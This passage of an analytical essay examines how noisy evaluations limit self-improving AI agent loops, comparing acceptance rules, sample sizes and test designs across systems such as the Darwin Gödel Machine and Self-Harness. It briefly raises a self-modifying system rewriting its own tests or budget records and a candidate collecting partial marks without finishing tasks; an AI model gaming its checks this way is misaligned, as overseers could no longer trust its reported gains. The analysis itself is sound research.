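The first test uses a significance level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These levels never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the loop runs, so if each test is valid, the probability that the loop ever accepts a change that doesn't help is at most 5%. Failed tests also use up their share of the 5%, and restarting the program doesn't restore it. The system can't be allowed to rewrite the tests, the marking or the record of how much of the 5% has been used, so there must be a part of itself that it can't modify.

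With at least 95% probability, every accepted change improves the chosen score, but the loop may not find or accept any improvements.

### The results in simulation

In one experiment, a program estimated the areas under 36 curves, and each loop adjusted how many slices the program used. The score was the percentage of areas estimated accurately enough. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 loops of 40 rounds under each acceptance rule. Loops that rejected every change stayed at 47.2%.

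| Acceptance rule | Final score | Paired trials per loop |
|---|---|---|
| Better on eight trials | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmed at 5% each time | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmed within a lifetime budget | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The lifetime budget used 8.9 times as many trials as the simplest rule, which achieved about 94% as much improvement even though most of its loops accepted at least one harmful change. The earlier calculation would lead us to expect this shortfall, because once a loop has found the best setting, no further proposal can help and some do harm. When the researchers required more accurate estimates, all three rules finished at 61.0%, and the stricter rules only used more trials.

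The lifetime budget did worse in a second set of simulations with invented effects. In the two simpler settings, a quarter of proposals gave a large gain, a fifth gave a gain of 0.05, 30% did nothing and a quarter caused a loss of 0.10. The large gain was 0.25 in one setting and 0.10 in the other. The bottom two rows of the next table are the paper's results, and the top two are original calculations from the same settings:

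| Acceptance rule | Final utility, large gain of 0.25 | Final utility, large gain of 0.10 | Trials per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Better on four trials | 1.20 | 0.29 | 160 |
| Confirmed at 5% each time | 1.30 | 0.12 | 6,000–6,500 |
| Confirmed within a lifetime budget | 1.25 | 0.03 | 6,700–7,100 |

Keeping every proposal works best because the average proposal in these simulations is slightly helpful. That won't be true of every loop, so the value of testing depends heavily on the quality of the proposals. When the large gain was only 0.10, thousands of trials left the loop with less than half the improvement it would have got from four trials per proposal.

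The lifetime budget reduced wrong acceptances. Across all four settings, 0.15% to 0.20% of its loops ever accepted a change that failed to help, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when each test used the 5% level. But almost all of the difference came from changes with no effect, so avoiding them barely improved the final result.

### What a lifetime guarantee costs

The budget makes weak improvements harder to accept as the loop goes on. For an effect of 0.10, with at most 512 trials, the power was 28.7% at the ordinary 5% significance level but only 4.6% at the level for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues show that no test with that level and number of trials could exceed 14.6% power, which limits how much a better test would help.

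Moderately larger tests would restore the power. By the standard sample-size formula, the tenth test needs about 2.8 times as many trials as a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the thousandth needs about six times as many. The problem is more serious for a loop that can't enlarge its tests. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a loop with a lifetime budget and a fixed limit on each test's evidence will accept only a finite number of changes, even if it runs for ever. The proof doesn't establish when the loop would accept its last change, and the bound is far too large to be a practical forecast.

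As the sample-size formula showed, the number of runs needed near a perfect score grows in inverse proportion to the remaining gap. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the worst case, this growth applies to any rule that rarely accepts a harmful change but accepts a real improvement at least half the time, even if the rule chooses tasks cleverly or stops early. In their experiment with data-science problems, 26% to 39% of generated changes appeared good enough in repeated tests, but only 2 of 288 passed the original strict test.

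The drawbacks of a strict test matter much less when candidates take a long time to produce and testing is quick. Wu and colleagues also ran their method on an image classifier, with three training options in each of two rounds. The first selected candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 paired trials, and the loop accepted it. The second had led by 0.4 points on development data, but the lead vanished in the confirmation test, so the loop rejected it. In a final check on other images, the rejected model scored 0.04 points higher than the one it would have replaced, so the decision made little difference. Training took about four hours in total, and each confirmation test took about half a minute. For an agent that needs hours for every task, testing could easily take much longer than producing a candidate.

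## How have self-improving systems coped with noisy tests?

Most self-improving agents so far have judged each change on a few dozen to a few hundred runs. Turning the paired sample-size formula around gives the smallest gain that a test of this size can reliably detect. If each version makes n runs on the same tasks and the two disagree on 25% of them, then at 80% power and the 5% significance level:

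δ = 2.8 × √(0.25 / (n + 7.84))

| Runs per version | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Where a loop used this many |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17 | Darwin Gödel Machine, most candidates |
| 128 | 12 | Self-Harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| 200 | 10 | Darwin Gödel Machine, leading candidates; Self-Harness on SWE-bench Verified |
| 360 | 7 | Self-Harness on AppWorld |

(The earlier figure of 17 points for Self-Harness treated its attempts as independent. Pairing lowers it to 12.)

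### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own tools and workflow while its underlying language model stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified. In each iteration, the system picked an existing agent, and a separate model read the log of one of that agent's failures and suggested an improvement. The agent then made the change to its own code.

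Each new agent first attempted ten tasks, which showed whether it could still edit code. If it could, it attempted 50 more. Only an agent that passed more than 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked among the top two so far attempted another 140.

The system stores every working agent in an archive, and test scores only affect how often it picks an agent to modify. Under the paper's formula, if agents have the same number of working offspring, one that scored 50% is about 1.9 times as likely to be picked as one that scored 40%, and about ten times as likely as one that scored 20%. An unlucky test therefore makes a good agent less likely to have offspring but doesn't eliminate it. Two of the final agent's ancestors had scored below their parents, and a loop that kept only higher scorers would have discarded both.

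One search took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Sixty test runs cost about $350, or nearly $6 each. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code. If those agents had 60 test runs each and the others had ten, testing cost at least $16,600, three quarters of the total. Confirming a single 2-point gain would take about 4,900 runs of the candidate, which would cost $29,000 at this price, more than the whole search.

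The best agent scored 50%, up from 20%. A 30-point gain is easy to detect, but the agent earned that score on tasks the search had used. A second experiment, on the coding benchmark Polyglot, gives a better idea of how much of the gain was real. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225. If the agent's results on the 50 tasks stayed the same, it solved about 29% of the other 175, up from 14%, which is roughly 60% of the gain measured on the search tasks.

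Zhang and colleagues also tested the improved agents on other benchmarks and with other models. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, which is good evidence of general improvement. The agent from the Polyglot search gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, which is too small a gain to confirm with 200 tasks. With two other models, the Polyglot agent gained 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three tasks out of 225 in each case. They take these results as a sign that the improvements carry over, but gains that small could easily be chance.

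### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Testing every new agent on a fixed batch of tasks can waste runs. An agent that has failed nine tasks in a row will still attempt the rest of its batch, using runs that could have gone to an older, more promising agent. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) lets the system decide after every run whether to create a new agent or try an existing one on one more task.

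The system chooses which agent to test by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random pass rate from the range that is plausible given the agent's record, then tests the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few runs has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tested again, while an agent with a long record of failures almost never is.

To choose which agent to modify, the system pools each agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose an agent and its nine descendants have made ten runs each and pass about half the time. The standard error is 16 percentage points for the agent's own score and 5 for the pooled score. The pooled score can show that a branch of the family tree is doing well, but not which edit was responsible.

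A high-scoring agent can be bad at producing better successors, even when its score is free of noise. Pooling also addresses this problem. In experiments on two benchmarks, the pooled score correlated at 0.78 and 0.63 with how well an agent's descendants eventually did, compared with between 0.27 and 0.44 for the measures that earlier systems used.

The system creates new agents more slowly as the search goes on. It adds one only when the number of runs so far, raised to a fixed power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. With a power of one half, 400 runs would allow 20 agents, an average of 20 runs each. Twenty runs can reliably detect only gains of about 27 points or more, so the search depends heavily on pooling.

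Wang and colleagues report that their method reached a best score of 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified, against 53.3% and 50.0% for two earlier methods, and used 2.38 times fewer processor-hours. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that this score comes from a subset of 60 tasks, so the three methods solved 34, 32 and 30 tasks. Differences that small are almost no evidence of which agent was best. The saving in computing time is the more important result. When tested on other tasks with a larger model, the agent matched the best officially checked human-built agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

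Small subsets are common in this research. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a later system in the same family, scored a reported 78.3%, also on 60 tasks. But it used a different language model, so the higher score doesn't show that its search was better.

A loop that spreads its runs thinly across many agents still has to choose a final one. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, uses a cautious estimate of each agent's pass rate, near the bottom of its plausible range, and considers only agents with at least five runs. This helps, but five runs is very few. At 95% confidence, an agent that passed five out of five has a lower limit of 55%, which is higher than the limit of about 51% for an agent that passed 60 out of 100.

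### Self-Harness

Self-Harness keeps one current version at a time and rejects any edit that lowers the score on either of its two task sets. It also re-tests the current version at the start of every round, so a lucky score doesn't carry over from one round to the next.

Besides the 64 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zhang and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 180 from AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps for payments, music and so on. Every version made two attempts at each task. The table shows the total gain in points for each model, with the smallest gain that each test could reliably detect:

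| Benchmark | Smallest detectable | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12 | 11.7 | 18.7 | 10.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 6.5 | 22.0 | 3.5 |
| AppWorld | 7 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 40.6 |

Each of the nine gains is the combined effect of all the accepted edits, yet only five are above the limit, so the loop could not have reliably detected the effects of most individual edits.

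The scores also rose on both task sets in all nine cases, but the acceptance rule makes that likely even if the edits do nothing. The paper calls the hidden set "held-out", but the loop uses it to choose edits, so it isn't an independent check. By the normal approximation, a useless edit that passes the rule will appear to gain about 5 points on Terminal-Bench and 4 on SWE-bench. GLM-5 gained 3.5 points in total on SWE-bench, and its gain on the hidden tasks was one extra pass in 66 attempts.

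The AppWorld gains are far too large to explain in this way, and some of the edits fixed obvious faults. In one task, GLM-5 acted on a list of transactions after reading only the first page. An accepted edit added an instruction to read every page.

The paper gives no total cost, but *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) shows how cheap such tests can be with a small model. It ran one round of harness improvement on 350 coding tasks, using the same tasks for the search and the final score. Testing the new harness once on all 350 tasks cost about $13, or 4 cents a run, and took 13 hours with eight tasks running at a time. At that rate, 4,900 runs would cost about $180 and take more than a week.

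### Eight validation tasks

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divided 60 bug-fixing tasks into 12 for development, 8 for validation and 40 for a final test that played no part in the search. Half of those 40 came from a software project not used in the search. Their method changed one part of the harness at a time and accepted a change only if it passed checks on the validation tasks and stayed within a token limit.

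After a search of 100 runs, the final harness solved 16 of the 40 unused tasks, while the original had solved 2. Forty tasks are enough to distinguish a gain of 35 points from noise.

The validation tests could have detected only very large effects. With one run on each of eight tasks, a candidate has to win at least six and lose none to reach the 5% significance level. Starting from a pass rate near zero, it would need a true pass rate of about 80% to do that four times out of five.

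The validation step rejected only one change, which raised the agent's turn limit from 12 to 18. The change improved results on the development tasks but worsened them on the validation tasks. Results from eight tasks are weak evidence of harm, but the change also exceeded the token limit, which was reason enough to reject it.

Shah and Kathrotia also tried rewriting the whole harness at once without validation. That version solved 17 of the 40 tasks, one more than the validated version. When they put a stronger model into both harnesses, the validated one solved 15 and the other 12. Neither difference is large enough to show that validation affected accuracy. The clear advantage of the validated harness was that it used about a tenth as many tokens per task with the original model.

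### A ceiling on what a rule can confirm

As these agents improve, a validation rule may become unable to confirm further gains. Cai and colleagues show how this happens with a rule that measures both how much a candidate gains on tasks the incumbent fails and how much it changes the results on tasks the incumbent passes. The rule limits that change, and as a precaution the calculation uses the maximum permitted damage for every candidate. A candidate is accepted only if its gain on the failed tasks outweighs that damage plus an allowance for measurement error.

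Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, D the maximum permitted change and E the allowance for error. The rule can accept a further improvement only if:

incumbent's score < 1 − (1 − Z)D − E

Suppose D is 5 points, E is 2 points and each task is marked pass or fail. The ceiling is then a pass rate of about 93.3%. At that level, a candidate that fixed every remaining failure would gain 6.7 points, but the rule would subtract 4.7 points for possible damage and 2 for error, leaving nothing. More testing would reduce E, but even perfect measurement would raise the ceiling to only about 95.2%.

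Cai and colleagues' second rule subtracts each candidate's measured losses instead of the maximum permitted loss, so it can accept a harmless improvement even when the incumbent is already above the first rule's limit. It still needs more precise measurements as the remaining gains shrink.

The lower bound on test runs mentioned earlier applies to any rule, including this one. Let u be the gap between the incumbent's average score and a perfect one. Imagine two candidates that differ only in their results on the tasks the incumbent fails. One closes half the gap, and the other makes it half as large again. When u is small, both candidates score well on nearly every run, so most runs don't help to tell them apart. Suppose a rule has at most a one-in-eight chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, and at least an even chance of accepting the good one. In the worst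 case, it must run the bad candidate at least this many times on average:

Z / (10u)

Halving the gap therefore doubles the minimum if the failure rate stays fixed. The bound is much too low to use as an estimate. With a failure rate of 20% and a gap of 1 point, it is only two runs, whereas the ordinary formula gives about 4,700 runs per system to confirm that a pass rate has risen from 99% to 99.5%. The theorem applies only when the gap is at most half the failure rate, so it suits graded marks, where a failed task may lose only part of its score. With pass-or-fail marks the gap equals the failure rate, so the theorem does not apply, but the elementary calculation near a perfect score already gave the same 1/u growth.

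### Good changes that failed the test

Cai and colleagues also tested whether a stalled loop lacks good proposals or rejects them. They used DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, and had a fixed model write changes to its own harness. The model wrote 96 changes in each of three ways: independently, with revision but no information about results, and with revision guided by results. They applied a validation rule to the changes using 48 tasks. They then audited every working change, including the rejected ones, on 56 other tasks with three new runs per task.

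| How the model wrote changes | Met the target in the audit | 90% interval | Passed validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39% | 14% to 65% | 2 of 96 |
| Revised without results | 26% | 3% to 48% | 0 of 96 |
| Revised using results | 34% | 13% to 56% | 0 of 96 |

The target was to gain at least 5 points of the overall score from previously failed tasks. With one run per task, a 48-task validation test can reliably detect only gains of about 19 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 780 runs, so the test was bound to reject most changes that just met the target.

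The audit figures are uncertain, with wide intervals. They count changes whose measured results met the target, not changes that the researchers confirmed as improvements. The target also allowed the pass rate on each previously solved task to shift by as much as 50 points on average, so a change could meet the target and still make the agent worse overall.

To check whether validation had rejected a real improvement, the researchers retested the three changes with the strongest audit results. The new runs confirmed one of them, with an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks at 95% confidence. Validation had rejected this change because the lower confidence limit for its gain on failed tasks was 3.8 points and the rule required 5, although the measured gain was 14.6 points.

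The model wrote its changes in groups of four. If 39% of the independently written changes were good and they were spread evenly across groups, about 86% of those groups would contain at least one good change. If only 14% were good, the bottom of the interval, about 44% of groups would. The loop adopted a change from only 2 of 24 groups, or 8%, so testing was probably the main limit for independently written changes. The interval for changes revised without results reaches down to 3%, so it remains possible that those changes were limited by a lack of good proposals.

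### Too few tests or too few good ideas?

The Darwin Gödel Machine was limited mainly by how few good changes it proposed. Nearly half of its new agents could no longer edit code, and more testing would not have made them useful. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that always built on the latest working agent, regardless of that agent's score. Its SWE-bench score rose only from 20% to 23%, which suggests that the average change helped very little.

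In another version, the original agent wrote all the changes, so the proposer never improved. With the same tests, this version reached 39%, compared with 50% for the full system. That difference is probably not just luck, since three repeats of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. However, the researchers did not repeat the SWE-bench searches. Testing still mattered because it took most of the money that could have paid for more proposals.

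Producing good proposals can also be hard. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), AI systems had to build agents for a range of benchmarks, and only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average score of the human-built agent. Four of those five used leading proprietary models.

The underlying model can also limit self-improvement. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had a fixed model rewrite its own harness for several text-based games. Scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four of them but did not improve on NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. Zhou attributes this to the model's limited ability and to a lack of useful feedback. These causes are hard to separate, because an agent that almost always fails provides little information about which changes help.

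Self-Harness found improvements on AppWorld that were large enough for its tests to detect easily. On SWE-bench, the gains with two of the three models were too small to distinguish from chance, so more proposals would have helped little without larger tests.

Iacob and colleagues found that a long search against a fixed test stalled because all the leading candidates looked about equally good. They then let the evaluator improve along with the agents, checking each new evaluator against a fixed set of known answers. For agents that write research papers, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the new search and 21.8% from the old one, after a similar amount of computing. One of the reviewers came from the new system, but the gap is about the same without it (42% against 26%).

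The new evaluator helped much less with mathematical proofs, where the two searches produced equally good agents at first. The search with the new evaluator moved ahead only after using about four times as many tokens as the other. With research papers, more runs would have measured the old evaluator's preferences more precisely, but that evaluator might still have missed the differences in quality that mattered, so having too few runs doesn't fully explain the stall.

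## How far can better experiments and better judgement reduce the cost?

Most of these loops tested a change by running each version on a batch of tasks and counting passes. A more careful experimenter can get the same evidence from fewer runs, and one who predicts results well can skip some tests. The examples below are original calculations from standard formulas. Unless otherwise noted, the incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks and their pass/fail results differ on 25% of them, so detecting a 1-point gain takes about 19,600 runs per system.

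### Fewer tasks

Researchers have made question-and-answer benchmarks much smaller. Hugging Face describes a study of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, in which cutting the computing power by a factor of 100 to 200 barely changed the ranking of models. tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 by using earlier models' answers to choose representative questions. Its error was about 2%.

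A self-improvement loop can't save nearly as much, because ranking very different models is far easier than detecting a small gain. It takes only about 40 tasks to distinguish two models that score 20 points apart, but nearly 500 times as many to detect a 1-point gain. If most models on a leaderboard are far apart, most of its tasks are unnecessary. But an incumbent and its edited candidate score close together, so an error of 2% could easily hide the difference. The two versions would share some of that error, but the 100 chosen questions reflect how past models differed, and a new edit may help on other questions.

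For agents, Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The method keeps only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%, which are the most informative. If a change multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, one run on a task the agent passes half the time provides as much evidence as 2.8 runs on a task it passes 90% of the time, or 25 runs on a task it passes 99% of the time.

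METR's results for GPT-5 suggest a similar saving. A loop that tested only on the third of long tasks where the model's results were mixed would need a third as many runs. It would miss any change that broke a task the incumbent always passes, so it should occasionally retest the dropped tasks.

Where each test involves training a model from scratch, Hugging Face found no general way to shrink the benchmark at all.

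In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues used saved versions of a training run to measure noise, and looked for better benchmarks as well as smaller ones. They compared each benchmark's noise with its signal, which they defined as how widely it spreads the scores of different models. Across 30 benchmarks, results from small models better predicted which large model would win when the ratio of signal to noise was higher. Dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark made it more reliable, even though this left fewer questions. Because signal here is the spread between different models, a benchmark with high signal could still be insensitive to one particular edit.

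### Finer marks

Pass-or-fail marking scores a near miss the same as a complete failure. How much information this loses depends on the pass rate. Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies from run to run along a bell curve, and a change shifts the whole curve slightly upwards. If the agent passes half its tasks, a pass-or-fail test needs 1.6 times as many runs to detect the change as a test that measures quality directly. At a pass rate of 90% it needs 2.9 times as many, and at 99% it needs 14 times as many. Partial credit therefore helps most when the pass rate is near 100%.

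Some benchmarks already award partial marks. PaperBench splits the work of reproducing its 20 research papers into 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. These provide much less information than 416 independent marks would, because one early mistake can lose dozens of them. Finer marking also helps only if the extra marks measure something that matters. A candidate could learn to collect more partial marks without finishing any more tasks.

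For questions with a short, known answer, a loop can do better still by using the probability that the model gives to the right answer as its score. A model that would answer correctly 70% of the time scores 0.7 without being asked repeatedly. This removes the run-to-run variance, leaving only the variance from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked comparison, with one attempt per question and the run-to-run variance from the earlier example, this method would cut the number of questions needed by a factor of five. The reduction is larger when the two systems are more alike.

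Heineman and colleagues found that scoring models by how well they predict the correct text usually gave a better signal-to-noise ratio than counting right answers. The method doesn't work for agents, because the probability that an agent will succeed over hundreds of steps can't be read directly from the model's output. Even a model that reasons before it answers can reach a different conclusion each time.

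### Stopping early

Successive halving is a standard way to choose among many candidates. A loop tests all of them briefly, drops the worse half, gives the survivors twice as many new runs each, and repeats. With 64 candidates and 10 runs each in the first round, each round takes 640 runs, and six rounds take 3,840. The two finalists will each have made 630 runs. Giving all 64 candidates 630 runs each would take about 40,000 runs, more than ten times as many.

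The Darwin Gödel Machine works in roughly this way, with batches of 10, 50 and 140 tasks. So does Flash-HELM, which Hugging Face describes as running cheap evaluations first and saving detailed ones for the top candidates.

Successive halving can eliminate the best candidate early. In this example, a candidate 20 points better than the others survives the first round about 96% of the time, but one that is 1 point better survives only about 54% of the time. The method therefore finds large improvements with little evaluation, but keeps or drops small ones almost at random.

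A loop can also stop a single comparison as soon as the result is clear, but only with a test designed for that. Repeatedly checking an ordinary test at the 5% level and stopping at the first significant result produces false alarms far more than 5% of the time. *PACE* avoids this with the same kind of betting test that Wu and colleagues used. Each time the two versions disagree on a task, the test bets half its imaginary money on the candidate, so eight wins in a row are enough to pass the required 20 units.

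ZayxShawn tried this on small language models that edited their own prompts for school mathematics problems. The starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised one model's accuracy by 57 points. The betting test accepted that edit and no others. It used about 18% fewer problems than the usual rule of running all 40 test problems and keeping any edit that scored higher (1,712 against 2,080). When a milder harmful instruction lowered accuracy by about 18 points, the betting test recovered about 14 of them.

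The betting test is much worse at detecting small gains. If two versions disagree on 10 of 40 problems, the candidate has to win the first eight disagreements to be accepted. More problems wouldn't solve this, because betting half the money each time is too much. The money tends to shrink unless the candidate wins at least 63% of the disagreements, which is a gain of about 6.5 points when the versions disagree on 25% of problems. Even with unlimited problems, the test would accept a real 1-point gain at most 8% of the time.

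Smaller bets correct this but take longer. The ideal bet for a 1-point gain is 4% of the money, and the test then needs about 15,000 tasks on average, about as many as a fixed one-sided test. Choosing that bet also requires knowing the size of the gain in advance.

Unlike Wu and colleagues' lifetime budget, the guarantee covers each candidate separately, so false acceptances can still build up over a long run.

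Another kind of sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, can also stop early when a candidate looks hopeless. With a one-sided 5% level and 80% power, Wald's formulas imply that it needs on average about 57% fewer observations than a fixed-size test when the candidate is useless, and 38% fewer when the candidate has exactly the gain that the test is designed to detect.

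Stopping a test early saves computing power but can add delay when tasks are long. If each run takes four hours, a developer with enough computers can do all the runs at once and finish in four hours, but splitting them into ten batches and checking the results after each could take up to 40 hours.

### Testing several changes at once

A loop with several changes to try can test them together and still measure each one separately. Take two edits to a harness, A and B. The loop runs four versions, with these pass rates:

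| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50% | 52% |
| With A | 53% | 55% |

We measure A by comparing the bottom row with the top row, which gives a gain of 3 points, and B by comparing the right column with the left, which gives 2 points. Both comparisons use every run. Statisticians call this a factorial design.

The loop can test ten changes at once by switching each one on or off at random in every run, then comparing the runs that had a given change with those that didn't. It doesn't need to try all 1,024 possible versions. On separate tasks, at a 50% pass rate, detecting a 1-point gain takes 39,200 runs on each side, or 78,400 in total, and the same runs can be used for all ten changes. Testing the changes one at a time against a shared set of incumbent runs would take about 431,000 runs. The gap widens with the number of changes, and with a hundred, testing one at a time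 would take about 50 times as many runs as testing them together.

A factorial design partly avoids the cube rule. It still needs k² times as many runs to detect effects k times smaller, but it only needs them once, so the total grows with k² instead of k³.

The trouble is that changes can interfere with each other. Suppose the version with both edits passes only 49% of the tasks, perhaps because A tells the agent to save a draft early and B tells it to plan everything first:

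| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50% | 52% |
| With A | 53% | 49% |

Edit A gains 3 points without edit B and loses 3 with it, so its average effect is zero. Edit B loses 1 point on average. A loop that selected edits only by their average effects would discard both, though A alone would have gained 3 points.

The loop could check for interference, but measuring how much B alters the effect of A takes four times as many runs as measuring an average effect of the same size, and ten changes form 45 pairs. A factorial design therefore works best for changes to unrelated parts of a system. The changes also have to be available at the same time, so the loop can't test them together if each idea comes from studying the result of the last one.

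A cruder method is to put all ten changes into one candidate and test it once. If every change gains 1 point and none interfere, this takes only 392 runs per system. But if half of them do harm, the total gain could be close to zero, and the loop would have to split up the changes and test again to find the good ones.

### Proxy measures

A proxy measure is a cheap measurement that predicts an expensive one. For example, one version of PaperBench grades an agent's code without running it. Hugging Face reports that this halves the cost of the agent's work and cuts the cost of grading by 85%, but this version can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

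The value of a proxy depends on how closely it follows the thing that matters. Imagine that candidates' true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a loop can measure the proxy perfectly:

| Correlation between the proxy and the true effect | Direct test that is equally useful |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 250 tasks |
| 0.5 | about 830 tasks |
| 0.9 | about 10,700 tasks |

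Even a mediocre proxy is as informative as several hundred runs. If typical effects are half as large and the correlation stays the same, each of these figures quadruples, so good proxies become more valuable as improvements shrink. However, adding tasks can always make a direct test more accurate, while a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 can never do better than its figure in the table.

In AI research the most common proxy is a small training run. Training a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the data takes about a hundredth of the computing power, so a developer can try many methods. But some methods that help small models do nothing for large ones. Developers therefore train models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results (a scaling law), and extrapolate it to full size.

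Extrapolating from small runs adds noise, and the extra runs needed to reduce it use up much of the computing power saved. Suppose a developer compares two methods using runs that take 1% and 10% of the full computing power, and extends the trend in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolated difference is then about 2.2 times as noisy as a direct comparison between two full-size runs. Matching the noise of the direct comparison takes about five runs of each size per method, which together use 55% as much computing power as one full-size run. Small runs save far more than this only if the developer can trust that a method's advantage stays much the same at larger sizes. Less noisy measurements also help. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks with less noise gave smaller errors in scaling-law predictions.

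Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. It has especially little noise because it averages a graded score over a very large number of tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a vast amount of text. Pachocki therefore proposes that developers use loss to compare their progress and agree on safety standards.

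Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out whatever a model gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example from the published figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

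Loss can even rank two models in the wrong order. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137. In the same report, Kaplan also objects that a developer could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Kaplan was worried about companies dodging a limit, but a self-improvement loop that judged changes by loss would also wrongly reject these harmless changes.

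Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress does not show up in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a loop that measured only loss would miss about half of recent progress. Loss is no use to a loop that edits its harness, because the underlying model stays the same.

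### Better judgement

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI models and in people, using eight new research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model or person being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end processor.

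They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. If a model needed 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20, its multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Its result covers seven of the eight tasks because it refused one. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

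The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the recent change is mainly in how quickly models reach a good result, and less in how good their final result is.

These tasks had precise scores that usually took less than ten minutes to compute, so TasteVal is a good test of choosing experiments but a poor guide to research in which measurements are slow and noisy. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model was compared with had been able to see the scores.

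Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. A self-improvement loop with this habit would make the mistakes that larger tests are meant to prevent, though the habit should be one of the easier ones to correct.

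More thinking can replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions and listed the results that would make it abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, but the confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes zero.

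### Predictions in place of tests

Bayes' rule shows how a good prediction reduces the number of runs needed. After a test, the odds that a change works equal the odds before the test multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the results are if the change works than if it doesn't.

Suppose a change either gains 2 points or does nothing, and the loop keeps it once the odds that it works reach 19 to 1 (95% certainty). If the change works, each task raises the logarithm of those odds by an average of δ²/(2d), where δ is the gain and d is the share of tasks on which the old and new systems disagree. With δ = 0.02 and d = 0.25, that is 0.02² / (2 × 0.25) = 0.0008 per task.

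| Chance that the change works, before testing | Strength of evidence needed | Tasks per system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | about 6,400 |
| 50% | 19 | about 3,700 |
| 80% | 4.75 | about 1,900 |
| 95% | 1 | none |

Confirming a change that has a 50% chance of working takes a little over half as many tasks as confirming one that has a 10% chance. But most of the reduction comes from testing fewer bad ideas. A loop tests an average of ten candidates for each success if 10% of its ideas work, and two if half of them do. If useless candidates take as many tasks as good ones, the two effects together reduce the number of tasks per success nearly ninefold.

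Predictions of how much a change will help work like any other proxy, except that they take almost no resources to make. If they correlate at 0.5 with the true effects, each prediction is as useful as the 830-task test in the earlier table.

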